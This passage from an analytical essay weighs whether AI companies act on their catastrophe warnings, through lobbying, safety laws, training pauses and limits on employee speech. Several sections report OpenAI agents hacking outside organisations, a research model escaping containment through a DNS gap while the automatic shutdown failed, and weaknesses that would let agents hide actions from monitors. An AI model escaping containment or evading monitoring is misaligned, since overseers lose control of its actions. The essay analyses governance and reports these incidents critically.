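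This is good evidence that reading about extinction doesn't make people stop caring about bias or job losses. But a person can rate both worries highly, while newspapers have limited space and legislatures have limited time. The experiments measured what individuals felt shortly after reading five headlines, not which stories editors chose to run over several years, which bills lawmakers dropped, or which researchers failed to get grants. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research on how people come to see AI as human, also treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes herself made a modest claim, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

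Talk of extinction may not hold the public's attention well enough to distract it. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about existential risk have not mobilised the public in a lasting way, and that concern rises more when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They work for groups that want better messages about AI, so their argument is partly advice to their own side.

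AlgorithmWatch argues that talk of catastrophe served the companies by influencing politicians. In early 2023, it says, European politicians were discussing discrimination, polluted information and deepfakes, and were negotiating the AI Act, which the companies saw as a serious threat to their profits. That March, Elon Musk and other executives signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute calling for a pause in training the most powerful models, but did not pause. In a speech that September, European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen repeated the words of the extinction statement and, seconds later, praised the "voluntary rules" that American companies had designed. A few months later, according to AlgorithmWatch, she pushed to weaken much of the Act.

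The speech supports this view because it combined fear of extinction with trust in the companies' own rules. But the order of events does not show that one caused the next. Governments also worried about falling behind America and China, which would be reason enough to weaken the Act. The EU still adopted it in 2024, with rules on discrimination and deepfakes. AlgorithmWatch itself presents its account of the executives' motives as a guess, using the word "perhaps".

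Policymakers have continued to address present harms. Swoboda and colleagues cite President Biden's executive order on AI, which covered bias, fraud and lost jobs, and Governor Gavin Newsom's decision in 2024 to sign several California bills on deepfakes while vetoing one on catastrophic risk. California did pass a law on frontier AI the following year. Swoboda and colleagues also point out that searches for AI ethics and funding for organisations in that field had grown or held steady. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* notes that Britain's House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems.

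These examples show that talk of extinction did not push present harms off the agenda altogether, but not whether present harms would have received more attention without it. To find out, researchers would have to count articles, hearings and grants over several years and estimate what would have happened otherwise. On current evidence, the distraction claim is probably false for ordinary readers and unproved for institutions.

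### Why a benefit does not make a warning false

Warnings of an AI catastrophe can be true even if they benefit the companies that make them, just as fire is a real danger even though fear of it helps sell smoke alarms. Whether AI could cause a catastrophe depends on what AI systems can do and how well people can control them, not on whether chief executives warn of extinction to raise money.

People can also believe something that benefits them, as Greg Brockman seems to have done when he called the moral high ground OpenAI's "biggest tool". Bristow and colleagues, who wrote their guide to reduce hostility between the two sides, accept that the existential-risk story has value for companies, but they list this as a complication rather than a refutation. Andreessen's comparison similarly implies that some campaigners are sincere, because bootleggers are useful only to a campaign that already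 has Baptists.

An executive's warning about AI is weaker evidence of danger if the executive benefits from giving it. If Altman would have reason to call AI dangerous whether or not he believed it, his saying so should do little to persuade a listener. Warnings from people who gain nothing by giving them, or who give something up, are more informative. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate, left Google in 2023 so he could talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected the company, and he has warned of catastrophe ever since.

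There is the same reason to discount what the companies' accusers say. Sacks and Andreessen are venture capitalists, and complying with new rules might cost their start-ups money. LeCun worked for Meta while it was giving away its models, and has since founded AMI Labs, which is betting on a different kind of AI from the one OpenAI and Anthropic sell. The Decoder remarked that his warnings of an AI bubble were partly self-interested. He may still be right about open models, and his argument deserves an answer on its merits for the same reason that Amodei's does.

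## Whether the companies acted on what they said

Executives give up little by issuing a warning, whether or not they are sincere, so it is better to judge the companies by what they did when acting on their warnings required a large sacrifice. An act is evidence of sincerity to the degree that it requires the company to give something up and would not benefit an insincere company.

Suppose an observer thinks a company is as likely to be sincere as insincere, and that a sincere company would support a strict safety law 60 per cent of the time and an insincere one 20 per cent of the time. If the company supports the law, the probability that it is sincere rises to 75 per cent (odds of 60 to 20). If it opposes the law, the probability falls to about 33 per cent (odds of 40 to 80). But if an insincere company would support the law as often as a sincere one, perhaps because the law would hurt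 its competitors more, its support is no evidence of sincerity, however much compliance costs.

Nobody can measure these probabilities for a real company, so the test depends on judging what else could explain its actions. Even a leader who fears AI may refuse to slow down, because they believe someone careless would then build it first. The test is therefore better at detecting whether a company will accept restraint than whether its leaders are afraid.

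### Laws in Europe and California

In May 2023, the month he asked the US Senate for licensing and signed the extinction statement, Altman said in London that OpenAI might stop operating in the European Union if it could not comply with the AI Act. Days later he said OpenAI had no plans to leave. In June, Time magazine published a document in which OpenAI had argued to European officials the year before that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Google and Microsoft had also lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk, and the text the European Parliament approved that month did not treat them that way.

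OpenAI had a reasonable defence, since Altman wanted licences for models far more capable than GPT-3, and GPT-3 could hardly have caused a catastrophe. But OpenAI was asking for rules on systems nobody had built while resisting rules on a product it was selling, and an insincere company would have done the same.

Companies could not use that defence against SB 1047, a 2024 California bill, because it dealt with the dangers their executives had warned about. The bill would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to plan against catastrophic harm and be able to shut the models down, and the state could have sued those that failed to do so. OpenAI opposed the bill that August, arguing that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill could drive companies out of California. Anthropic first asked for changes, including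 some that reduced the state's power to act before any harm had occurred. After legislators adopted many of them, Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September.

Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is fairly good evidence that the company acted on what it said, since it was volunteering for legal duties that most of its industry was fighting. Full support for the original bill would have been stronger evidence. Musk also backed the bill, which would have applied to xAI. But he was suing OpenAI at the time, and xAI was still behind OpenAI, so he had less to lose from a law that burdened the leading companies.

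SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, required much less. Large developers must publish their safety policies, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. Anthropic endorsed the bill three weeks before the signing and gave up little by doing so, because it already published such a policy. OpenAI did not endorse the bill while legislators were debating it. That August, it wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal or European arrangements instead. Nathan Calvin of Encode accuses OpenAI of using intimidation to undermine the bill.

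A year later, OpenAI described its record more favorably. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer, wrote that OpenAI "has supported" SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, another law on AI safety and transparency. Its support for SB 53 evidently came late.

Lehane also asked Congress for mandatory safety rules and endorsed four more California bills, on independent safety assessments, standards for AI auditors, protections for young people who use chatbots, and screening of synthetic DNA. He admitted that OpenAI had earlier declined to endorse some of them and said it had reconsidered because AI had recently become much more capable. All four had already passed the legislature, so OpenAI risked less by endorsing them than it would have when legislators could still make them stricter. But the governor could still have vetoed them,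 and the endorsements made a veto a little harder.

One of Lehane's requests was for a law requiring companies to promptly notify any organisation whose security their models had broken through during development. OpenAI's own agents had broken through the security of several organisations that summer. In June, one got around restrictions on an Australian government website with health statistics, and the authorities did not hear about it until September, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

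In May 2026 OpenAI published a *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the requirements of California's law and the EU AI Act. The framework is evidence that the laws changed what OpenAI wrote down, but not that OpenAI acted on its own stated concerns, because any company would have had to comply.

### Rival political funds

In August 2025 a group of investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a political fund of more than $100 million that supports candidates friendly to the AI industry. Its backers included Andreessen's firm and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big* (Goldman, 2026) describes Brockman as the fund's biggest donor and reports that people consider Lehane a force behind it. One of the fund's main targets was Alex Bores, a candidate for Congress in New York who had written the RAISE Act. So OpenAI's president was paying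 to defeat the author of a law that OpenAI later listed among those it had supported.

Brockman spent his own money, so the fund's choices are not formally OpenAI's, but they are still hard to reconcile with the view that he was sincere. If he meant what he wrote in 2018, that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", he might have opposed a badly drafted safety law, but he would have had less reason to try to keep its author out of Congress. He may have believed that state laws would slow American companies and let China win. The fund's other donors, who mostly dismiss talk of extinction, wanted the same outcome for commercial reasons.

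In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that backs candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. The gift antagonized people in Washington, including some close to the White House who already accused the company of regulatory capture. The sum was small for Anthropic, about four hours of revenue at the $47 billion annual rate it had reportedly reached by May. The gift is stronger evidence that Anthropic wants regulation than of why it does, because a company seeking rules that suited itself would also fund sympathetic candidates.

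### OpenAI's April 2026 proposals

On 6 April 2026 OpenAI published "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age", a 13-page paper by its global affairs team. Its proposals included public wealth funds, shorter working weeks, audits of AI systems and incident reporting. Altman compared them to Franklin Roosevelt's New Deal.

Anton Leicht, a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment, thought the ideas were changes too large to happen without hard political work. He called the paper "comms work to provide cover for regulatory nihilism", meaning that it would make OpenAI look constructive while nothing got regulated. Soribel Feliz, who had advised the US Senate on AI, told Goldman that she had heard all of it in the Senate's forums in 2023 and had the handwritten notes to prove it. She did not think the ideas were wrong, but she saw no mechanism for putting them into practice.

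Others were kinder. Lucia Velasco, an economist at the Inter-American Development Bank, thought OpenAI was right that governments had fallen behind, but did not want the conversation to end "with the same company that started it". Even Calvin, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed in 2025, thought the paper was a real improvement on the company's earlier ones and liked its suggestions on audits and incident reports. He hoped OpenAI's executives would now stop attacking politicians who proposed the same things.

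Leicht also suggested a more demanding version, in which the industry would put its political money and lobbying skills behind the agenda. OpenAI moved partway towards this in September by endorsing specific bills, so "nihilism" is too strong a description of its policy by then. But the April paper committed OpenAI to nothing, so it isn't evidence of whether the company was sincere.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

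Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each would require. It committed the company to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind. This was the most specific promise of restraint any of the companies had made, though it would be expensive for Anthropic only if the company had to pause.

Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy several times. In May 2025 it went beyond the policy by applying stricter safeguards to a new model, Claude Opus 4, before establishing that the model needed them. Days earlier, however, it had narrowed the security standard for such models by dropping protection against sophisticated insiders.

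The third version, published in February 2026, dropped the commitment to pause regardless of what competitors did. Anthropic now separated the steps it would take alone from those it thought the whole industry should take, and promised to publish regular reports on its models' risks. Time reported that the company still planned to delay development if it was leading the race and considered the risk of catastrophe significant. Jared Kaplan told the magazine that it would not help anyone if Anthropic stopped training while others went ahead.

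Kaplan's argument is serious, and many safety-concerned researchers accept it. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. People who joined or defended the company because of its promise had relied on a commitment that Anthropic withdrew once competition made it hard to keep. In September 2026, Amodei promised the UN Security Council to slow down as far as safety required, which sounds like part of the old commitment without the written policy behind it.

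OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 similarly allowed the company to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. The Future of Life Institute noted that Google DeepMind updated its framework twice in 2025, adding dangers such as "rogue AI". Such policies had become normal by then. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found in its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* that nine companies had set thresholds for dangerous capabilities. One of them was Meta, whose leaders mostly play down the risk of catastrophe, so having a policy is weak evidence of what a company's leaders believe.

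In August 2026, days before OpenAI announced its first pause, Anthropic explained in one of its new risk reports why it would not pause. In the 186-page report, the company argued that pausing its most capable models was unnecessary as long as its safeguards held. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that Axios reporters called this a reversal of roles, since Anthropic had usually been the more openly cautious of the two.

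### OpenAI's first training pause

OpenAI paused some of its training in late July 2026 after discovering that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, and announced the pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error, for the latest models the company intended to release. OpenAI also stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored this work in stages. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at the time of the announcement.

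OpenAI's second reason was preliminary evidence that its forthcoming model Astra had reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. The *Preparedness Framework* already required safeguards during the development of any such model, whether or not OpenAI planned to release it. To that extent, the company was keeping an earlier promise despite commercial pressure.

OpenAI wrote that the precautions caused "great cost and delays" to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring used about 20 per cent as much computing power as the model activity it monitored. Under the new rules, the monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying. If staff could not establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they were expected to stop the run.

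OpenAI had released Astra by 11 September, so the pause had not delayed it for long. Demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month plan. *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) mentions this shortage of computing power alongside Altman's talk of a voluntary slowdown with other companies. A company that can't meet demand loses less by postponing research, because it can use the same chips to serve paying customers. However, the shortage came after the first pause, and nobody has shown that it influenced either pause.

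Altman said that putting more effort into safety would have a cost. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026), he thought it would be worth it to maintain confidence that American companies were developing AI responsibly, which is a commercial reason as well as a moral one.

The first pause also weakens the common excuse that competition prevents any laboratory from slowing down alone. The "Pacing the Frontier" petition made this argument in July, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped to shape its wording, according to Axios. OpenAI then stopped some of its most important training for two weeks, alone, and released a leading model soon afterwards. A company can evidently pause briefly and remain competitive, though a six-month pause might be different.

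### The case record

The table applies the test to the main acts. The second pause appears in it briefly, because it needs a fuller account.

| Company and date | Act | Cost | Self-interested explanation | What the case shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 to 2023 | Lobbied against treating general-purpose models as high-risk in the EU | Almost none | Cheaper compliance | It resisted rules on products it already sold |
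| OpenAI, August 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | Some criticism | Fewer duties and lawsuits | Evidence against sincerity, unless it really expected a federal law |
| OpenAI's president, 2025 to 2026 | Funded Leading the Future | Brockman's own money | Friendlier legislators | Stronger evidence about Brockman than about the company |
| OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Paused some training for two weeks | Delays and extra computing power | Less risk of another hacking scandal | It will accept short, costly restraint after an accident |
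| OpenAI, September 2026 | Endorsed four California bills | New audits and duties | Goodwill at a late stage | Weak evidence of a change of mind |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Paused its most capable models again | Up to 11 days and one abandoned training run | Less legal and political danger | Fits more than one account |
| Anthropic, 2022 | Did not release Claude before ChatGPT | The chance to launch first | It may have underestimated demand | Fairly good evidence of sincerity |
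| Anthropic, August 2024 | Gave SB 1047 qualified support | Possible lawsuits, anger in the industry | Reputation, and a bill it had helped to soften | Moderate evidence of sincerity |
| Anthropic, September 2025 | Endorsed SB 53 | Very little | Competitors would have to match its existing practice | Weak evidence |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Gave $20 million to Public First Action | Little money, some political enemies | Allies in Congress | It wants regulation, for whatever reason |
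| Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its unconditional promise to pause | Some trust | Freedom to keep up with competitors | Its voluntary promises can give way to competition |
| Google, 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | Some criticism | Fewer duties and lawsuits | The company did not follow Hassabis's warnings |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Added dangers to its safety framework | Staff time | Governments expected such policies | Very little |
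| xAI, August 2024 | Musk backed SB 1047 | Possible lawsuits | It would also burden OpenAI | Weak to moderate evidence |

There is less evidence about Google than about the other companies. Hassabis has warned of catastrophe about as consistently as anyone, but he runs a division of a much larger company, and Google has made no comparable sacrifice that would show how much his warnings influence it.

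### The pause that began on 20 September

On 20 September an OpenAI research model was practising searching for information on an offline copy of the web. The system that translates website names into numerical addresses was not fully filtered, and the model used the gap to send questions to a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, as TechSpot reported, and the run continued for two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand. The August rules would normally have ended the run about two hours sooner.

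OpenAI had set out in advance why it considered this training safe. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," it wrote in its incident report, quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). The company first stopped the affected run, and only later decided to stop all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It made this public on Friday 25 September. Two days earlier, when the public did not yet know about the new escape, Altman had told the Security Council that OpenAI had slowed down on its own before and would do so again.

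OpenAI said it would resume training once it had confirmed that the gap was closed and had attacked its own defences to look for others. It also abandoned the model involved and planned to train a new one with better alignment. In *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, Kahn (2026) pointed out that this was the first escape the company had reported since improving its security in August, which suggested that the improvements were not enough.

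Training resumed on 1 October, so the wider pause lasted between six and eleven days, depending on when after the 20th OpenAI decided on it. Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that the company did not announce the restart until 23 October. In the meantime it had barred internet access and set teams of AI agents to break out of their own restricted environments. They found previously unknown flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression program. In November OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards, including keeping models in restricted environments during research, and testing their alignment and monitoring them closely when staff use them.

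The September pause supports the view that the companies sincerely took up the concern, because it looks like what a frightened but determined company would do. The escaped model had only used a chatbot for help with a research question, yet OpenAI stopped all its best models. No law required this, and the White House was hardly demanding it. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that President Trump said that week that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". OpenAI also published the embarrassing details, including the failed shutdown. A sceptic would answer that a sincere company would not have restarted so quickly after discovering that its safety case was wrong.

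The view that the companies absorbed the optimists also explains the pause well, especially how it ended. OpenAI treated the escape as a fault to find and repair, and used AI agents to help look for other faults. This is the optimists' programme, and here it partly worked. But OpenAI wrote the conditions for restarting and decided when it had met them. On 28 September, during the pause, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any such training continued. An outside pessimist might have asked whether better documents were enough when the last safety case had just failed.

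Some of the monitoring also depends on reading the model's written reasoning. Research at Anthropic and elsewhere has found that this reasoning does not always reflect what a model is doing, as Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted. Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI knew this and had designed its training to reduce the chance that models would learn to hide their intentions. If the optimists are wrong that this problem is manageable, their presence made the restart look safer than it was.

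The view that the companies pushed the pessimists aside explains the least about this case. At first sight the pause counts against it, because OpenAI did a small part of what the pessimists had demanded for years. Its supporters can reply that OpenAI had disbanded its Superalignment team two years earlier, and that nobody in charge seems to have considered stopping for good. Evidence that cautious staff lost an internal argument and then lost their positions would support the view, but the dates of the pause don't show this, and nothing in the public record shows who argued for a longer pause or what happened to them.

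Critics who think talk of catastrophe serves the companies can best explain the pause as damage control by OpenAI. The Senate was already investigating the Hugging Face attack, and OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites, as Condon reported. Another break-in could have brought lawsuits or a government order to stop, so even a company that did not care about extinction would probably have paused for a week. Critics could also say that OpenAI wanted to advertise how powerful its models were, but this explanation is much weaker, because a company doing that would have little reason to admit that its shutdown system had failed.

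The pause is therefore good evidence that OpenAI takes loss of control over its current models seriously, but much weaker evidence of why. Either sincere fear or prudent self-interest could explain it, because an escaped agent is dangerous to the company as well as to other people.

### Acts that separate the accounts

Many of the companies' actions fit every account. A frightened company would publish a safety framework, sign a petition for an international slowdown and ask Congress for national rules, but so would one that wanted good publicity or employed optimists to reassure the public. TechSpot reported that calling for a coordinated slowdown had helped to trigger an antitrust lawsuit, but the companies did not expect this, so the lawsuit doesn't show why they made the call.

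SB 1047 is better evidence for distinguishing between the companies, because it would have immediately burdened those that had given the warnings. OpenAI and Google opposed it, which supports the critics' view of them, while Anthropic's qualified support favours the view that its warnings were sincere. Brockman's political spending and the attack on Bores also count against OpenAI's sincerity. The end of Anthropic's unconditional promise to pause is a reason not to rely on a company's good intentions. It does not clearly count against the sincerity of Anthropic's leaders, who had always said that they feared letting careless competitors win.

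OpenAI's September pause followed an accident, lasted no longer than the repairs, and did not require outsiders' agreement to end. A pause that differed in any of these ways would be a more decisive act. METR and Redwood Research had reviewed OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year and found several weaknesses, one of which would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had since fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards. By late October, three weeks after training resumed, neither group had verified the fixes, according to Reuters.

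On 30 November Altman and Brockman proposed something closer to such a test. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, they called for shared limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities, and for developers to have to show that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each limit. They wrote that OpenAI's pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage. But they did not specify where the first limit would be or what evidence a developer would need to pass it. If OpenAI named a limit in advance and stopped there while a competitor went past, self-interest would be a poor explanation for its decision to stop.

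## Whether employees can say what they think

Outsiders learned that OpenAI's Superalignment team never got its promised computing power when people familiar with the team's work told a reporter. Much of what the public knows about the frontier companies comes from insiders in this way. If their jobs keep them from speaking, the public hears a biased sample of expert opinion.

If half of a company's researchers thought it was reckless and half thought it was careful, but the critics were only a quarter as likely to speak in public, listeners would hear four reassuring opinions for every critical one. The bias could also run the other way. At a company whose leaders often warn of catastrophe, employees who think the fear is overblown may keep quiet.

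Employees might hold back because a contract forbids criticism, because they own shares in the company, because the company must approve what they publish, or because they do not want trouble with colleagues.

### Contracts

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes Kelsey Piper, then a reporter at Vox, who saw a copy and reported that the promise lasted for life and that even admitting the agreement existed would break it. People who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned.

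Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's shares. He apologised for the provision and said he had not known about it. Days later Vox published leaked company documents containing the threat to take back shares, and Altman and other senior executives had signed them, according to Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent*. Altman could have signed the documents without reading them, but his signature makes his ignorance harder to excuse.

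Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their shares, whether or not they had signed. According to Quartz, OpenAI also dropped the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released people from existing promises, unless the company had made the same promise in return. In the LessWrong discussion *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that this exception covered Sutskever and probably the Anthropic leaders who had worked at OpenAI. If so, some of the people who know OpenAI best may still not be free to criticise it.

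Because the agreements were secret, people reading the work of a former OpenAI employee who did not criticise the company could not tell whether that person had no criticism or had promised not to voice it. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 wrote in the same discussion that the company had released them from the promise not to criticise it, but apparently not from the promise to keep the agreement secret. They had to ask OpenAI's permission before saying they were free to speak. The post that began the discussion listed former employees who might still be bound, at least 12 of whom were working on AI policy and six on safety evaluations.

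Anthropic had used secret agreements too. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who left in 2022 after six months, accepted a cash payment as part of a separation agreement that included one of these. He wrote in *Neel Nanda's Shortform* that he had undervalued his ability to speak freely, and that Anthropic released him when he asked. McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that the company had never made anyone's earned shares depend on such an agreement, and that everyone who had signed one could now say so.

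Ordinary confidentiality agreements are still in place, and they cover much more than trade secrets. In *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders explains that a trade secret is something a competitor could use to copy a system, while confidential information is anything about the company that is not public, including internal discussions and safety work with no commercial value. An employee who watches a company rush its safety tests may therefore be free to criticise only what outsiders already know.

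William Saunders had worked at OpenAI, and he was one of 13 people who signed *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024. The open letter asked AI companies to promise four things:

- They would not ban criticism about risk, or punish it by withholding shares or other earned benefits.
- They would set up an anonymous way to report concerns to the board, regulators and an independent organisation.
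- They would let staff raise concerns in public, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
- They would not retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks after other methods had failed.

Eleven of the signatories came from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. Nanda, who had moved to Google DeepMind, was the only current employee of any company to sign openly. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* criticized the group for calling OpenAI reckless without offering many details. The lack of detail is a good reason not to treat the letter as proof of recklessness, but the signatories' main complaint was that they could not legally give details. The four withheld names also suggest that current staff at OpenAI were afraid.

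### Company shares

Daniel Kokotajlo, the OpenAI researcher who later co-wrote *AI 2027*, refused to sign the company's exit agreement in 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that this put nearly $2 million in shares at risk. His willingness to risk that much is evidence that he was sincere, and it shows how much money a person could stand to lose under OpenAI's terms by keeping the freedom to speak.

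There is less evidence that the threat changed what people said. A former OpenAI employee now at METR had signed the agreement but could not recall worrying about a financial penalty. They assumed that reasonable, factual criticism was allowed. They had also sold all their OpenAI shares to avoid a conflict of interest with METR's work, which took a while because OpenAI allowed sales only at certain times and did not let them donate the shares or give them to a colleague.

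Owning shares can discourage employees from criticizing their company even if nobody threatens them, since a warning that leads to strict rules or lost customers may make the shares worth less. The sums at stake have grown. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that in September 2026 Anthropic was preparing to list its shares at a valuation that might approach $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly hoping for more than $1 trillion. A public listing could eventually make staff more independent, because they can sell their shares and leave, but they have more to lose until they sell.

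### Review of publications and statements

Companies commonly check research before their staff publish it, partly to protect trade secrets. The best-known dispute over these checks is about AI's present harms. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which supports insiders who want to raise concerns, Timnit Gebru's manager at Google approved her paper on the dangers of language models in 2020, but executives blocked it and pushed her out. The dispute became public because Gebru fought the decision. When a researcher quietly accepts such a decision, outsiders never learn that the paper existed.

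For AI risk, most of the evidence consists of rules and personal accounts. Carlsmith wrote that Anthropic would have to approve anything he published about his work there. Miles Brundage left OpenAI partly to publish more freely. In 2018, DeepMind gave researchers guidance on how to answer questions about existential risk. None of these shows a company suppressing a particular finding about catastrophe. Anthropic has also allowed some very blunt writing, including Evan Hubinger's essay arguing that alignment remains unsolved.

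### Caution among colleagues

The former OpenAI employee at METR thought that many researchers, including themselves, had felt unable to share honest criticism of the companies with anyone but a few people they trusted. The former employee first blamed confidentiality agreements, then the companies' informal power. A company can lose interest in joint research with a critic or make life harder for the critic's friends on its staff. The last reason was that researchers like to be seen as neutral experts, not campaigners. This would still discourage criticism even if the companies dropped every restrictive contract.

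Current employees have described similar worries. *Call on AI Companies*, a 2025 appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, quotes one who expected that using the official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another did not know the procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. These are anonymous remarks gathered by campaigners, so they show that such fears exist but not how common they are.

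A firing that might be retaliation can frighten employees as much as one that clearly is. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. As Sayidali and colleagues argue, almost nobody could prove that the firing was retaliation, and her former coworkers have to decide what to risk without knowing whether it was.

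### What the law protects

Whistleblower laws usually protect people who report illegal acts. LawAI notes that California's law already covers AI companies' employees in the state. But training a dangerous model may not be illegal, so lawmakers have begun to write AI-specific protections.

SB 53, California's frontier AI law, passed in September 2025, forbids developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or making them sign contracts that prevent such reports. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), also requires large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give the person who made a report monthly updates on what they have done about it. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a punishment, the company must prove with clear and convincing evidence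 that it would have acted the same way without the report.

The law protects only employees whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, objects that the law leaves out contractors, outside auditors and most other staff, and that the harm threshold is too hard to prove. The law protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and people inside the company, but not to newspapers or the public, so a researcher who posts a warning on social media is not protected.

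Since 2 August 2026, the European Union has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act from retaliation, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. AIWI explains that this protection applies to people whose contracts come under EU law. It therefore doesn't cover most staff in San Francisco.

In August 2026, the United States had no federal law specifically protecting AI whistleblowers. Senators Chuck Grassley and Chris Coons proposed one in 2025, arguing that companies' severance and confidentiality agreements have a "chilling effect" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, 2025). Their bill would protect reports of substantial dangers even when nobody had broken a law. In June 2026, they tried to attach nearly identical protections to the annual defence bill. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues support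 the 2025 bill in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2026), but warn that it could leave out evaluators whom companies hire to test their models.

Four AI companies told the Future of Life Institute in late 2025 that they protect employees who report concerns in good faith, even if those employees are not certain (*Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). Earlier that year, five of the six companies that the *Call on AI Companies* campaign examined had not published their whistleblowing policies. AIWI told Transformer that one company sent the campaigners a cease-and-desist letter after they contacted its staff (*Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*).

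### "Pacing the Frontier"

Despite all this, many employees do speak. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had hacked outside companies, staff from several frontier companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then improve faster than people could understand or control it. Society might need "the option to buy time", they argued, but every company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody had the tools to coordinate a slowdown.

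The signatories therefore asked only that the US government "support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools" with which the world could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

The letter opened with 1,134 signatures, soon had 1,171, and passed 1,300 by September. The signatories included:

- Anthropic: Dario Amodei, his co-founders Jared Kaplan, Jack Clark, Chris Olah and Benjamin Mann, and Jan Leike.
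- OpenAI: the chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the chief research officer, Mark Chen.
- Google: Jasjeet Sekhon, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment.
- Meta: the chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and the director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue.
- Thinking Machines, a younger company: its chief scientist, John Schulman, formerly of OpenAI and Anthropic.

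Seventy-six people added comments in a personal capacity, and some went well beyond the letter. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that the world was "locked in a deadly race towards an intelligence explosion" and had to coordinate to survive. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, worried that efforts to reduce the risks might not keep up with new models. Schulman wanted the companies to start designing ways to coordinate voluntarily before the government got involved.

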